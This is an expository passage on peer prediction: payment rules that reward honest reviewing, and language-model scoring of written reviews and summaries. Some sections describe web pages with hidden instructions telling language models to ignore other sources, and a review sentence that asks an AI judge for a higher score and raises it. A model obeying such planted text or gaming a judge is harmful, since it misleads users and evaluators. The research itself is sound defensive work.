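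The *data processing inequality* guarantees that a dishonest report cannot raise this payment, and its proof takes a few lines. Let *X* be the reviewer's signal, *R* her report and *Y* the peer's report. She produces *R* from *X*, perhaps with the help of a coin, but without seeing *Y*. What *X* and *R* together reveal about *Y* can be added up in either order:

I(*X*; *Y*) + I(*R*; *Y* | *X*) = I(*R*; *Y*) + I(*X*; *Y* | *R*).

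The term I(*R*; *Y* | *X*) is zero, because someone who already knows the signal learns nothing more about *Y* from the report. I(*X*; *Y* | *R*) cannot be negative. Hence I(*R*; *Y*) ≤ I(*X*; *Y*), so no report earns more than the true signal. The proof doesn't assume that the peer is honest, since *Y* is whatever the peer chose to report. The same argument applies to the peer's choices, so the reviewer also earns the most when her peer tells the truth.

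Suppose a lenient reviewer writes "good" for half of her bad impressions. The mutual information between her reports and those of an honest peer drops from 0.066 to 0.022 nats, so she loses two thirds of her pay.

Other measures of dependence obey the same inequality, and Kong and Schoenebeck show that Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule is based on one of them, the sum of the absolute values of the Delta matrix's entries. In the example, this sum is 4 × 0.09 = 0.36, twice the 0.18 that the rule pays.

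Swapping the labels loses no information, so swapped reports still earn 0.066 nats. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no truthful mechanism can avoid this without prior information about the items. If a mechanism without that information paid more for honesty than for swapping, it would pay more for swapping in a world where good and bad trade places, because swapped reports there look the same as honest reports in the original world.

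A little outside knowledge is enough to break the tie between honest and swapped reports. Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, score probability forecasts against peers' reports, and whoever runs their mechanism needs to know only whether the event happens more or less than half the time. For example, someone who wants forecasts of which studies in a journal will replicate would need to know whether most of them do. Shnayder and colleagues doubt that swapping is a practical threat, since people would have to coordinate on it and would gain nothing over honesty.

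### How many items it takes

A mechanism receives reports, not their probabilities, so it has to estimate the mutual information. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) explains why, with a fixed number of items, no payment rule has an average exactly equal to the mutual information. The probability of any particular series of reports on *d* items is a product of *d* probabilities, so the average payment is a polynomial in those probabilities, whereas mutual information involves their logarithms and is not a polynomial.

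Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, avoided this by replacing the logarithm with a determinant. With two labels, the rule needs four items, split into two pairs. A pair scores +1 if each reviewer called one item good and the other bad, and they agreed on which was good. It scores −1 if each reviewer used both labels but they disagreed on which item was good, and 0 if either reviewer gave both items the same label. The payment is the product of the two pairs' scores. In the balanced example, honest reviewers have an expected score of 0.18 on each pair and an expected payment of 0.18 × 0.18 ≈ 0.032.

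A reviewer's strategy multiplies the table of joint probabilities by a matrix whose determinant lies between −1 and 1. The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, so no strategy pays more in expectation than honest reporting, whatever the peer does.

Kong's rule needs 2*C* items for *C* labels, or ten for a five-star rating. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* that with two labels and three or fewer items, every rule of this kind pays nothing on average. With four or five items, Kong's rule is the only one that pays anything on average, apart from rescaled versions of it. Kong's later paper proves that 2*C* is the minimum for any number of labels. It also shows that if one reviewer gives stars and the other answers yes or no, no fixed number of items is enough to reward the one who gives stars.

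With so few items, the payment is very noisy. In the balanced example, honest reviewers get nothing from about 92% of four-item batches. Aznag and colleagues derive the version of the rule with the lowest variance for two labels and any number of items. With three or more labels, the rule can also fail to reward real knowledge, because the determinant is zero for some tables in which the two reviewers' signals are clearly related.

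Kong's guarantee assumes that a reviewer treats every item by the same rule. A student grading a stack of essays may not, for instance if she is reluctant to fail all of them. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, proves that honesty is still her best response if her peers do treat every item alike. But if two reviewers both write "good, bad, good, bad" without reading the items, they earn 1 every time, while honest reviewers would average only 1/4 even if their impressions always agreed. Showing each reviewer the items in a separate random order prevents this, unless both can base their reports on some easily noticed feature of the items, such as length. Frongillo also points out that the determinant rule generally stops being truthful when impressions come in degrees and the report form offers only a few options.

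### Ranking the guarantees

The literature uses four main terms for what these mechanisms promise:

- *Truthful*: honesty is an equilibrium. A flat fee meets this standard, since nobody gains by lying.
- *Informed-truthful*: no combination of strategies pays more than honesty by everyone, and any combination in which someone ignores her signal pays less.
- *Strongly truthful*: honesty by everyone pays more than any other combination, except that everyone relabelling in the same way may tie with it.
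- *Dominantly truthful*: honesty is an agent's best strategy whatever the others do, and beats everything except relabelling if she has an honest peer whose signal is sufficiently related to hers.

Every strongly truthful mechanism is informed-truthful, and every informed-truthful mechanism is truthful. Dominant truthfulness also implies truthfulness, but it doesn't fit into the same ranking. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule is strongly truthful but not dominantly truthful, because a reviewer whose peer swaps the labels expects −0.18 from honesty and +0.18 from swapping them too. A mechanism can also be dominantly truthful without being strongly truthful. Suppose it pays each reviewer the mutual information plus one point whenever her peer writes "good". Honesty is still her best strategy, because she cannot influence the extra point, but two honest reviewers expect 0.566 each, while two who always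 write "good" get 1 each.

| Mechanism | Guarantee | Items needed | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-prediction method | Truthful | 1 | How common good items are and how accurate impressions are |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule | Strongly truthful | 3 | That each label makes every other label less likely |
| Correlated Agreement | Informed-truthful | 3 | Which pairs of labels are positively correlated |
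| Correlated Agreement with estimated signs | Approximately informed-truthful | Many | Nothing |
| Shannon mutual information | Dominantly and informed-truthful | Unlimited | Nothing |
| Kong's determinant rule | Dominantly and informed-truthful | Twice the number of labels | Nothing |

The mechanisms that use several items all require the items to be similar enough that nobody can tell them apart before examining them. These mechanisms therefore suit a pile of essays on one question much better than a consultant's single report on a new product.

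Informed truthfulness is probably the most useful standard for designing a real system. Agents cannot earn as much by skipping the work, and those who do the work have no reason to lie. Dominant truthfulness protects an agent who doubts her peers, but she still earns nothing for her effort if they don't look at the items.

### When the average is not what matters

These guarantees all concern the average payment, which is what an agent cares about if her reward is proportional to her score. Many rewards aren't. For example, a platform may pay a bonus only for scores above a cut-off, and a student may care only about the letter grade.

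*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* shows how honest reporting can then be riskier than uninformative reporting. Suppose two reviewers report on two items, and Correlated Agreement uses each item once for the bonus and once for the deduction. In the balanced example, an honest reviewer scores +1 with probability 23%, −1 with probability 5%, and otherwise 0. A reviewer who always writes "good" always scores 0. Honesty has the higher average score, but if the platform bans anyone with a negative score, always writing "good" is safer.

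Prizes can tempt reviewers in the other direction. Under the Peer Truth Serum, with 90% of items good, the highest payment for one item is 3.85, for a match on "bad". An honest reviewer gets it 10% of the time, while one who always writes "bad" gets it 26% of the time. Always writing "bad" is therefore the better strategy if only the top score wins a prize.

A mechanism is *stochastically dominant truthful* if, whenever the peer is honest, an honest agent is at least as likely to reach any given score as she would be with any other strategy. Anyone who prefers higher scores should then be honest, whatever her attitude to risk and wherever the cut-off is set. None of the established mechanisms has this property without strong assumptions about the signals.

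The mechanism can pay by lottery, converting the score into a probability of winning a fixed prize. A score of −1 gives no chance of winning, 0 gives a 50% chance and +1 guarantees the prize. In the two-item example, the honest reviewer then has a 59% chance of winning, and the reviewer who always writes "good" has a 50% chance. Because the only outcomes are winning and not winning, a higher average score is equivalent to a better chance of the prize.

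But the lottery adds a lot of noise. If the score is the share of 100 questions on which two people agree, a single draw cuts the reward's sensitivity to effort, relative to its random variation, to a tenth. Splitting the questions into groups, holding a draw for each group and averaging the results restores some of that sensitivity.

For two labels, *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* proposes a more sensitive rule called *enforced agreement*. The mechanism sets a quota, for example 50 reports of "good" in 100. If a reviewer submits 60, the mechanism changes ten at random to "bad", then pays her for plain agreement with her peer. Overusing the popular label no longer helps, because the quota cancels it out. A lie can only replace reports that are more likely to match her peer's with reports that are less likely to.

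In simulations based on real judgements of whether chemical compounds were worth synthesising, 50 workers shared 500 tasks. Enforced agreement with a threshold bonus needed smaller payments to produce a given level of effort than any of the truthful mechanisms that paid in proportion to the score. With more than two labels, however, enforced agreement loses its protection against thresholds.

Stochastic dominance also assumes an honest peer, so it doesn't rule out equilibria in which no reviewer inspects the items. Suppose 90% of items are good and the quota is 74 reports of "good" in 100, the share that honest reviewers would produce. If the mechanism adjusts only the scored reviewer's reports to meet the quota, and her peer always writes "good", she matches on 74% of items whatever she submits, compared with about 67% if both reviewers were honest.

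## Scoring explanations written in ordinary language

The mechanisms described so far all start from a short list of possible reports. With two labels, a table of four probabilities shows how likely each report is given another, and with five-star ratings the table has 25 entries. Nobody can draw up such a table for paragraphs. Two reviewers almost never write the same one, so counting past reports doesn't help. Respondents also couldn't predict how many people will write each possible paragraph, as the Bayesian Truth Serum would require.

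A judge who collects only ratings loses most of what the reviewers know. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* that an editor often relies more on reviewers' arguments than on their scores. Yu (2026) writes in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* that existing peer-prediction methods also give reviewers no incentive to condense a detailed opinion honestly into a coarse rating.

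Lu and colleagues get the missing probabilities from a language model. The model is trained on a large amount of text to predict how likely each word is to come next, so it can estimate how probable one review is given another. A model used this way is called the *predictor*.

### The generative mechanism

The *Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism* is the method of Miller and colleagues with a predictor in place of the table. A reviewer's score is

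ln P(peer's review | her review).

The predictor reads her review and then goes through her peer's review one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each token a probability based on her review and the tokens before it, and the score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. The method needs only one item, and the reviewers don't have to predict anything.

Suppose a reviewer's peer criticises a paper for having no control group. Without the reviewer's own review, the predictor gave this criticism a probability of 0.02. Her review makes the same point in other words, which raises the probability to 0.20, so her score goes up by ln(0.20/0.02) = 2.3 nats. If her peer had not made the criticism, mentioning it would have lowered her score by 0.2 nats, because the probability of its absence would have dropped from 0.98 to 0.80.

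If she really noticed the missing control group, and the predictor is accurate, there is a 20% chance that her peer will mention it too. She expects to gain 0.2 × 2.3 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.30 nats by including it, even though her peer probably won't mention it. If she made the criticism up, the chance is 2%, and she expects to lose 0.15 nats.

The score for a whole review is a large negative number, because any particular long text is very improbable. The designer can offset this by subtracting the log-probability the predictor gives the peer's review without seeing the review being scored. The reviewer can't influence that number, so subtracting it doesn't change her incentives. If the predictor is accurate, the average score becomes the mutual information between the two reviews. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses a similar difference between log-probabilities to evaluate and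 train language models.

### Conditioning on the abstract

A reviewer can also improve her score by repeating what every reviewer can read in the abstract. If her review says that the paper proposes a new training algorithm, the predictor may raise the probability that her peer says so from 0.05 to 0.50, which earns her another 2.3 nats.

To prevent this, Lu and colleagues' *Generative Synopsis Peer Prediction Mechanism* shows the predictor a synopsis of the item, such as the paper's abstract, alongside her review. Her score is

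ln P(peer's review | her review, synopsis).

The predictor now assigns probability 0.50 to the sentence about the algorithm whether or not she repeats it, so repeating it earns her nothing. If the abstract doesn't mention the missing control group, that criticism still earns her 2.3 nats.

### How accurate the predictor has to be

Lu and colleagues' guarantee concerns a reviewer who can read a paper carefully, skim it or not read it. Let *X* be what she would conclude from reading carefully, *L* the part of *X* she would get from skimming, and *Y* the review of a careful and honest peer. The main assumption is that, for every possible *X*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of *Y* and the predictor's is at most ε, so the predictor's mistakes lower an honest, careful reviewer's average score by at most ε nats.

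Write H(*Y* | *X*) for the uncertainty about *Y* that remains for someone who knows *X*. The argument then has three steps:

1. A careful and honest reviewer expects a score of at least −H(*Y* | *X*) − ε.
2. A reviewer who skims expects at most −H(*Y* | *L*), however she words her review, because no forecast has a higher expected log score than the true probabilities given what she knows.
3. The difference is at least I(*X*; *Y* | *L*) − ε, where I(*X*; *Y* | *L*) is the *conditional mutual information*, meaning what a careful reading reveals about the peer's review beyond what a skim reveals.

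By the same argument, a reviewer who reads carefully scores at least I(*X*; *Y*) − ε more than one who doesn't read at all, and would gain less than ε by lying. Careful, honest reviewing is therefore an approximate equilibrium once the payments are large enough to compensate for the effort.

Suppose a careful reading costs a reviewer $40 of her time and reveals 5 nats about the peer's review, while a skim costs $10 and reveals 3. The designer pays $15 per nat so that the extra 2 nats cover the extra $30. If ε is 0.5, no reviewer can gain more than $7.50 by doing anything other than reading carefully and reporting honestly. Above $20 per nat, careful reading is certain to be worth more than skimming, but the most she could gain by lying about what she found also rises, to more than $10.

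At $15 per nat and with a perfect predictor, the skimmer still earns $45 for $10 worth of work. If a skim reveals only what is in the abstract, the synopsis version reduces that payment to zero, while a careful reading still scores 2 nats more than a skim.

Lu and colleagues call the accuracy assumption strong, and it is especially demanding for long texts because errors add up. An average error of 0.01 nats per token comes to 3 nats over a 300-token review, enough to cancel the 2-nat incentive in the example. Nobody can measure ε directly, because the true probabilities of different reviews are unknown. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the mechanism works with real language models.

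### Tokens, judgements and rewriting

Lu and colleagues calculated the scores in two ways. One, the *token* method, follows the definition. They told an open model, Llama 2, that it was the second reviewer of a paper and showed it the first review. They then recorded the probability it assigned to each token of the actual second review. This requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models.

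The *judgement* method works without them. GPT-4 splits both reviews into single judgements, then rates from −3 to 3 how strongly the first review contradicts or supports each judgement in the second. Each point up or down represents roughly a doubling or halving of the judgement's probability, and the score is the sum of the ratings. In one example, the first reviewer complained about a figure and about plots hidden in the appendix. GPT-4 gave a 3 to the second reviewer's complaint that the plots were hard to read, and a 0 to a suggestion on a topic the first reviewer had not raised.

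The judgement method is only a rough approximation because it treats judgements as independent and considers only those the peer actually made. A reviewer who makes up a complaint about a missing control group therefore avoids the 0.2-nat penalty when her peer doesn't mention one.

Style is a problem for the token method, because a review is also easier to predict from another that has the same tone or begins with the same kind of summary. Lu and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite every review before scoring, as a list of short statements of what the reviewer appreciates, criticises, questions or suggests. They also told the model to leave out details of the reviewed paper's methods and findings. This removes copied summaries, but it could also remove the details that make a criticism useful. In the example they print, a question about one step of a proof survived the rewriting.

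### Tests on paper reviews and restaurant reviews

Lu and colleagues tested the scores on 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews, and on 198,444 Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants. They used ICLR reviews from 2020, when hardly anyone could have used a language model to write one. In each trial, they scored one review against another of the same item, then replaced the first with a worse version and scored it again. They ran 500 trials for each ICLR test and 1,000 for each Yelp test.

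The table shows how far the average score fell, using the plain mechanism, the token method and rewritten reviews:

| Change to the first review | ICLR | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced with a review of another item | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| Every other sentence deleted | 5.1 | 0.5 |
| Every other judgement deleted | 8.9 | 0.4 |

All six drops were statistically significant, but those from deletions on Yelp were tiny compared with the variation between trials. Lu and colleagues suggest that Yelp reviews are harder to predict because they are shorter and more varied. For comparison, they scored the reviewers' numerical ratings alone. When they swapped in a review of another ICLR paper, the average drop was about one standard deviation for the text and a third of one for the ratings, so the text contained much more information.

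The researchers then replaced human reviews of ICLR papers with reviews that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote after reading the papers. A positive number means the human review scored higher on average. The numbers in different rows are not on the same scale.

| Version of the score | Human minus GPT-3.5 | Human minus GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, rewritten reviews | 10.0 | 2.9 |
| With abstract, rewritten reviews | 9.2 | 5.4 |
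| Plain, original wording | 8.1 | −0.5 |
| With abstract, original wording | 13.8 | 12.9 |

With rewritten reviews, both versions of the score ranked human reviews first, GPT-4's second and GPT-3.5's third. Relative to the variation between trials, the gap between GPT-4's reviews and human ones was about two and a half times as large when the predictor saw the abstract, as expected if much of what GPT-4 wrote was already in the abstract. With the original wording, the score without the abstract did not separate GPT-4's reviews from human ones. The score with the abstract did, but it was almost the same for the two models' reviews. Lu and colleagues suspect that a writing style shared by the two models influenced the predictor.

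The score differences between human and GPT-4 reviews varied widely around these averages, with a standard deviation of 20.5 under the plain score and 14.7 with the abstract. Since the differences roughly follow a bell curve, the human review would have scored higher in about 56% of pairs under the plain score and 64% with the abstract. That makes the scores a poor basis for judging a single review, though they may be good enough for paying a reviewer over hundreds of reviews.

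The results also depend on the models available in 2024. Lu and colleagues assumed that expert reviewers wrote better reviews than GPT-4, so they treated the experts' higher scores as evidence that the scoring worked. If a newer model writes better reviews than the experts, higher scores for the experts would be evidence that the scoring fails. The researchers also edited existing reviews instead of paying anyone, so the experiments show how scores change when reviews get worse, but not how reviewers would behave if they were scored this way.

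### Scoring texts claim by claim

The plain mechanism has the same uninformative equilibria as the method it is based on. If all reviewers write only "Good paper", a predictor given one such review can easily predict the next, so everyone scores far higher than with long, honest reviews. Mechanisms that use several items solved this problem for labels by subtracting the agreement between reports on different items. Lu and colleagues leave extending this solution to text for future work.

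One way to make that extension is to split texts into *atomic claims*, statements that each assert a single thing, and treat each claim as an item. In principle, splitting a text can lose information but cannot add any. However, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* that language models often judge single facts more reliably than long passages. In their tests, a score based on separate statements was the most resistant to padding and rewriting.

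Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, apply this idea to search engines that answer questions by summarising web pages. In their example, a user asks what to do in Paris today. Three pages warn of a dangerous storm, while two others promote an outdoor amusement park and contain hidden instructions telling language models to ignore everything else. The site owners want to appear in the summary, so the mechanism can reward them with visibility instead of money. It scores each page as follows:

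1. A language model summarises the other pages and splits the summary into atomic claims. The page therefore has no influence on the claims that it is scored on.
2. The model records whether each page supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim.
3. The mechanism scores the page against each of its peers by Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, treating each claim as an item.
4. It averages these scores over all claims and peers, and only pages whose average is above a threshold go into the final summary.

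If half of the claims are true, and two pages address all of them and are right about 80%, each page has an expected score of 0.18, the same as the two reviewers in the earlier example. The expected score is 0.09 for a page whose writer deliberately reverses position on a quarter of the claims, and 0 for a page that contradicts every claim. Accurate pages can also score low. A page that addresses only half of the claims has an expected score of 0.09, and if 90% of the claims are true, even two complete and honest pages have expected scores of only about 0.065. Jiang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.06.

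When a page must pass a threshold to be included, its owner wants the best chance of passing, which may not come from the highest average score. Jiang and colleagues prove that honesty becomes the best strategy as the number of claims grows, assuming that different pages make independent mistakes and that a page's peers are informative on average. Their bound for a limited number of claims is very cautious. In the example with a score of 0.18, it would take nearly 12,000 claims to guarantee that an owner who reverses a quarter of the page's positions gains no more than 1% of the value of being included. If the chance of inclusion instead rises linearly with the score, honesty is the best strategy with far fewer claims. Jiang and colleagues still prefer the threshold because reliable and unreliable pages had clearly different scores in their experiments.

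Those experiments used 1,100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries, and 1,299 from ClashEval, which covers topics such as news and drug doses. For each question, a language model wrote seven pages. Four were full and correct, one was correct but very brief, one contained a plausible falsehood, and one contained instructions meant to hijack the summary. The table shows how often the final summary gave the right answer:

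| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Keeping only claims that most pages support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Removing low-scoring pages | 72.3% | 77.1% |

The ordinary summaries were usually wrong even though five of the seven pages had the right answer. In another test, the researchers added four pages that contradicted every claim. Simple majority scoring rewarded these pages for agreeing with one another and ranked the hijacking page above the truthful ones. Under peer prediction, the four pages scored close to zero and the truthful pages stayed ahead.

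The main test was easier than real search in one respect, because its four good pages paraphrased the same reference answer and so were bound to agree. Real websites are less uniform and sometimes copy one another's mistakes. The method also scores a page only on claims taken from other pages, so a site owner could be accurate about everything the others discuss, pass the threshold and slip one false claim of her own into the summary. Scoring added about $0.07 per question, which is a lot for a search engine, though Jiang and colleagues suggest running it on a sample of queries to build a record of which sites are reliable.

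### Scoring against a trusted review

If the judge has a reference text it trusts, it can score reports against that text and doesn't need honest peers. *ElicitationGPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) introduced the method mentioned earlier for scoring students' reviews of each other's homework. A language model compares a student's review with the instructor's point by point. The score for each point also depends on how often the instructor's verdict on it was favourable across the submissions for that assignment.

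Suppose the instructor finds that 80% of the proofs handle the base case correctly. The scores for that point are:

| The student's review | Instructor says it is correct | Instructor says it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Says it is correct | 0.625 | 0 |
| Says it is wrong | 0.375 | 1 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A student who hasn't read the proof expects 0.5 whatever she writes. If she always writes "correct", for instance, she expects 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.5. A student who has checked the base case expects 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7. Spotting a rare mistake earns the most, as it did under the Peer Truth Serum.

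Wu and Hartline prove that honesty is the best strategy if the language model reads the reviews correctly and students either know a point for certain or know nothing about it. If the model makes mistakes, they prove only that a student who hasn't looked at the submission cannot do better on average than by writing "I don't know", even if she words her review to exploit the model's errors. Asking GPT-4 to grade the reviews directly gives no such guarantee. When Wu and Hartline added a sentence to each review asking for a slightly higher score, GPT-4's grades rose by between 0.10 and 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

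They tested the method on 628 reviews by 59 students in three university courses and compared its ranking of the students with the instructor's. One version scores only the two topics that the instructor's reviews cover in most detail, so students get no credit for easy remarks about length or typing errors. Its rank correlation with the instructor's scores was between 0.63 and 0.65 in all three courses, where 1 would be an identical ranking. GPT-4's direct grades did better in the two undergraduate courses (0.84 and 0.73) but worse in the graduate course (0.43). The method's scores also matched the students' overall course grades better than the instructor's scores for the reviews did, though with only 12 to 24 students per course, this could be partly chance.

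A proper rule can still give marks that an instructor would find strange, since it may count a remark about layout as much as one about a fatal error. In *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, Lu and colleagues search among proper rules for the one whose scores are closest to the instructor's. On 22 assignments from the two undergraduate courses, the fitted rule's scores correlated at 0.72 with the instructor's marks for individual reviews, compared with 0.29 for ElicitationGPT. In the assignment that the paper examines in detail, the rule gave more weight to an answer's correctness than to its clarity. Because the fitted rule is proper, honesty is still a reviewer's best strategy, which isn't the case when the instructor's marks are used directly.

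The instructor doesn't have to review every submission. If she checks a random tenth and multiplies their scores by ten, each student's expected reward is the same as if she had checked them all. The students must not be able to guess which submissions she will check, and they must accept that their rewards will vary more.

Where an expert can check a few cases, doing so is usually better than using peer scores, because a student's best strategy no longer depends on what the other students do. That matters in a class, where students talk to each other. Lu and colleagues' paper on the generative mechanisms cites a 2016 finding by Alice Gao and others that peer prediction in peer grading has an equilibrium in which all students use the same low-effort shortcut, and that no other equilibrium is better for all of them. Checking suits large batches of similar reports that an expert could verify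 at a reasonable cost. It doesn't help the firm with its consultant, because the firm has only one product to ask about and nobody who could write the reference.

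## Whether text scores can be inflated without adding information

The data processing inequality implies that no change a reviewer makes to her report can give it more mutual information with a peer's review than her own observations have. But calculating the mutual information would take the true probability of every possible pair of reviews, so her score has to be a language model's estimate of it. The inequality doesn't cover that estimate, so a polite opening sentence could raise it, and she will add one if it does.

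For labels, designers can close this gap. Kong's determinant rule gives a reward whose average exactly equals the information measure it is based on. Aznag and colleagues found another measure that can be rewarded this way. It works for any number of labels and needs fewer than three items on average, if the mechanism can vary how many it uses. Neither method helps much with paragraphs, because the same paragraph almost never appears twice.

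For text, the guarantee weakens as the estimate's error grows. Xu and colleagues (2026) assume that the average score is within ε of the true information for every version of a text that the writer might submit. A manipulated text then scores at most ε above its true information, which is no greater than the original's, and the original scores at most ε below its own. Manipulation can therefore raise the average score by at most 2ε, minus any information it destroys. If ε is 0.5 nats, a reviewer whose padding destroys 0.3 nats of information might still gain up to 0.7, but one who destroys more than 1 nat will lose on average.

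The assumption is hard to satisfy because the writer chooses the text. An estimate may be accurate for ordinary reviews but badly wrong for a review written to exploit it, so the guarantee needs experimental support.

### GEM

An overlapping team had already run some. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, introduced GEM, the Generative Estimator for Mutual Information. It adapts the generative mechanism to measure the quality of texts:

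GEM = ln P(peer's review | her review) − ln P(peer's review).

As before, a language model first rewrites both reviews, and a version called GEM-S also shows the predictor the abstract.

The researchers compared GEM with a *model judge*, a language model that simply grades each text. On about 180 student reviews of 30 project proposals, the grades from GPT-4o had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the instructor's. GEM-S reached 0.48 and GEM 0.43. The team then altered reviews of 300 papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2023, in ways that should not have raised their scores. The table gives the average change in standard deviations:

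| Change to the review | GPT-4o as judge | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every other sentence deleted | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Replaced with a review based only on the abstract | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Rephrased by GPT-4o | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Meaningless sentences added | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

GPT-4o's scores changed much more than GEM's when sentences were missing. But GPT-4o rated reviews by a model that had seen only the abstract higher than reviews by people who had the whole paper.

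### A score from a yes-or-no question

Like the token method, GEM needs a model's internal probabilities. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, replace it with a question that any language model can answer: do these two texts come from the same source? Their mechanism works as follows:

1. Two agents each write about the same set of sources, for example by summarising the same articles.
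2. The mechanism forms real pairs, in which both texts are about one article, and shuffled pairs, in which they are about different articles.
3. A language model, called the *critic*, judges whether the texts in each pair share a source.
4. The score is the critic's true-positive rate (the share of real pairs it recognises) plus its true-negative rate (the share of shuffled pairs it rejects), minus one.

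If the critic recognises 90% of real pairs and rejects 80% of shuffled ones, the score is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. If the summaries are so vague that the critic labels 60% of both real and shuffled pairs "same source", the score is 0.6 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.

With the best possible critic, the score equals the *total variation distance* between real and shuffled pairs. This is half the sum, over all possible pairs of texts, of the absolute difference between the pair's probability when the texts share a source and when they do not. It runs from 0, when the two kinds of pair look the same, to 1, when a critic could always tell them apart. In the balanced example with two labels it is 0.18, the same as the payment under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.

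A critic's mistakes can only lower the expected score, so on average the score never overstates the distance. A writer may still be able to raise her score without adding information, by making her text easier for a fallible critic to match.

Robertson (2025), in *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation*, explains why a yes-or-no answer is enough. Estimating mutual information requires judging how many times more likely a pair is to occur with a shared source than without one, while estimating total variation requires judging only whether the pair is more likely. Among the standard measures of this type, the *f*-divergences, only total variation has this property.

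### What a limited number of pairs can establish

A designer who wants a firm guarantee needs a lower bound, which is a number calculated from sample pairs that, with high confidence, does not exceed the true mutual information, however people write. McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that such a bound has to be small. A bound with 99% confidence, calculated from *N* pairs, will almost never exceed 2 ln *N* + 5 nats.

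Robertson and Koyejo extend this theorem to other measures. Each measure has a function *f*, which is *t* ln *t* for mutual information and ½|*t* − 1| for total variation. If a method guarantees a lower bound with confidence 1 − δ, then for any whole number *k*, the bound it calculates from *N* pairs is, with probability at least 1 − δ − 1/*k*, no greater than

*f*(*M*)/*M* + (1 − 1/*M*) *f*(0), where *M* = 2*kN*².

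The ceiling is ln *M* for mutual information and 1 − 1/*M* for total variation. With 1,000 pairs and *k* = 100, the ceiling for mutual information is about 19 nats. If two long reports shared 100 nats, a designer would need about 4 × 10²⁰ pairs before any method could establish it. With the same 1,000 pairs, the ceiling for total variation is already within a hundred-millionth of its maximum of 1.

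The proof compares two cases. In the first, people choose from an enormous number of possible texts. In the second, the common texts are just as common, but only *M* different pairs can occur. A sample of *N* pairs is too small to contain any of the rare pairs twice in either case, so counting repetitions cannot show which case the sample came from. A safe bound must therefore hold in the second case, where the mutual information cannot exceed ln *M*. Total variation can be almost 1 in both cases, so the same requirement barely lowers a bound on it.

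The theorem covers only methods that count how often each pair of reports occurs. A language model can also recognise when two reports make the same point in different words, so the theorem doesn't show that GEM fails. McAllester and Stratos recommend an estimator with no guarantee because it gave realistic results in their experiments. The theorem also limits what a method can establish, but it doesn't show that any method reaches that limit. For total variation, though, a useful bound is easy to get. If the critic in the earlier example had scored 0.70 on 1,000 real and 1,000 shuffled pairs, the designer could be about 97% confident that the true distance was at least 0.67.

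A bounded score is a disadvantage for anyone who wants detailed explanations, because further insight doesn't raise the score once the critic can always recognise a shared source. For a review of a scientific paper, a summary of the paper's topic may be enough for the critic to do this.

### Attacks on summaries

Robertson and Koyejo tested the score on two collections of translations, seven of summaries and one of paper reviews. For each source, GPT-4o-mini wrote nearly 30 versions under different instructions. Some were faithful, and some kept the content but used an odd style, such as poetry or bureaucratic language. For others, the model was told to alter facts, hint at invented conspiracies or do as little work as possible. The same model then acted as the critic and, for comparison, as a judge of which text was better.

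The researchers measured detection by the *area under the curve* (AUC), which here is the chance that a pair of faithful texts outscores a pair with only one faithful text. Guessing gives 0.5. On translations and summaries, the total-variation score had an AUC of 0.70 to 0.77, while a judge that could see the source had 0.65 to 0.74. On paper reviews, the total-variation score had an AUC of only 0.54, and the judge had 0.48.

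They then attacked the scores on summaries of 200 Reddit stories by changing the texts' appearance while leaving their content alone:

| Attack | Total variation | Estimated mutual information | Generative mechanism | Judge with source | Judge without source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.66 | not given |
| Changing the case of letters | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
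| Inserting format tags | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Padding with a row of X's | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Inserting short codes | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Total variation stayed above 0.70 throughout, while the judge with access to the source ranged from 0.54 to 0.67. However, much of that difference existed before the attacks, and two of the four attacks hardly affected this judge. Total variation has a clearer advantage over the estimate of mutual information, which lost more under every attack. All four attacks also inflated the total-variation scores, by 0.03 to 0.11, but mostly preserved the ranking.

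The score is much better at detecting some kinds of dishonesty than others. On news summaries, faithful versions averaged 0.70 and versions with altered facts averaged 0.37. But versions with invented conspiracies averaged 0.62, nearly the same as the human-written reference summaries at 0.64, presumably because a conspiracy theory about an article still identifies the article. The judge did worse on this comparison, giving the conspiracy versions 0.70 and the human summaries 0.23 even with access to the article.

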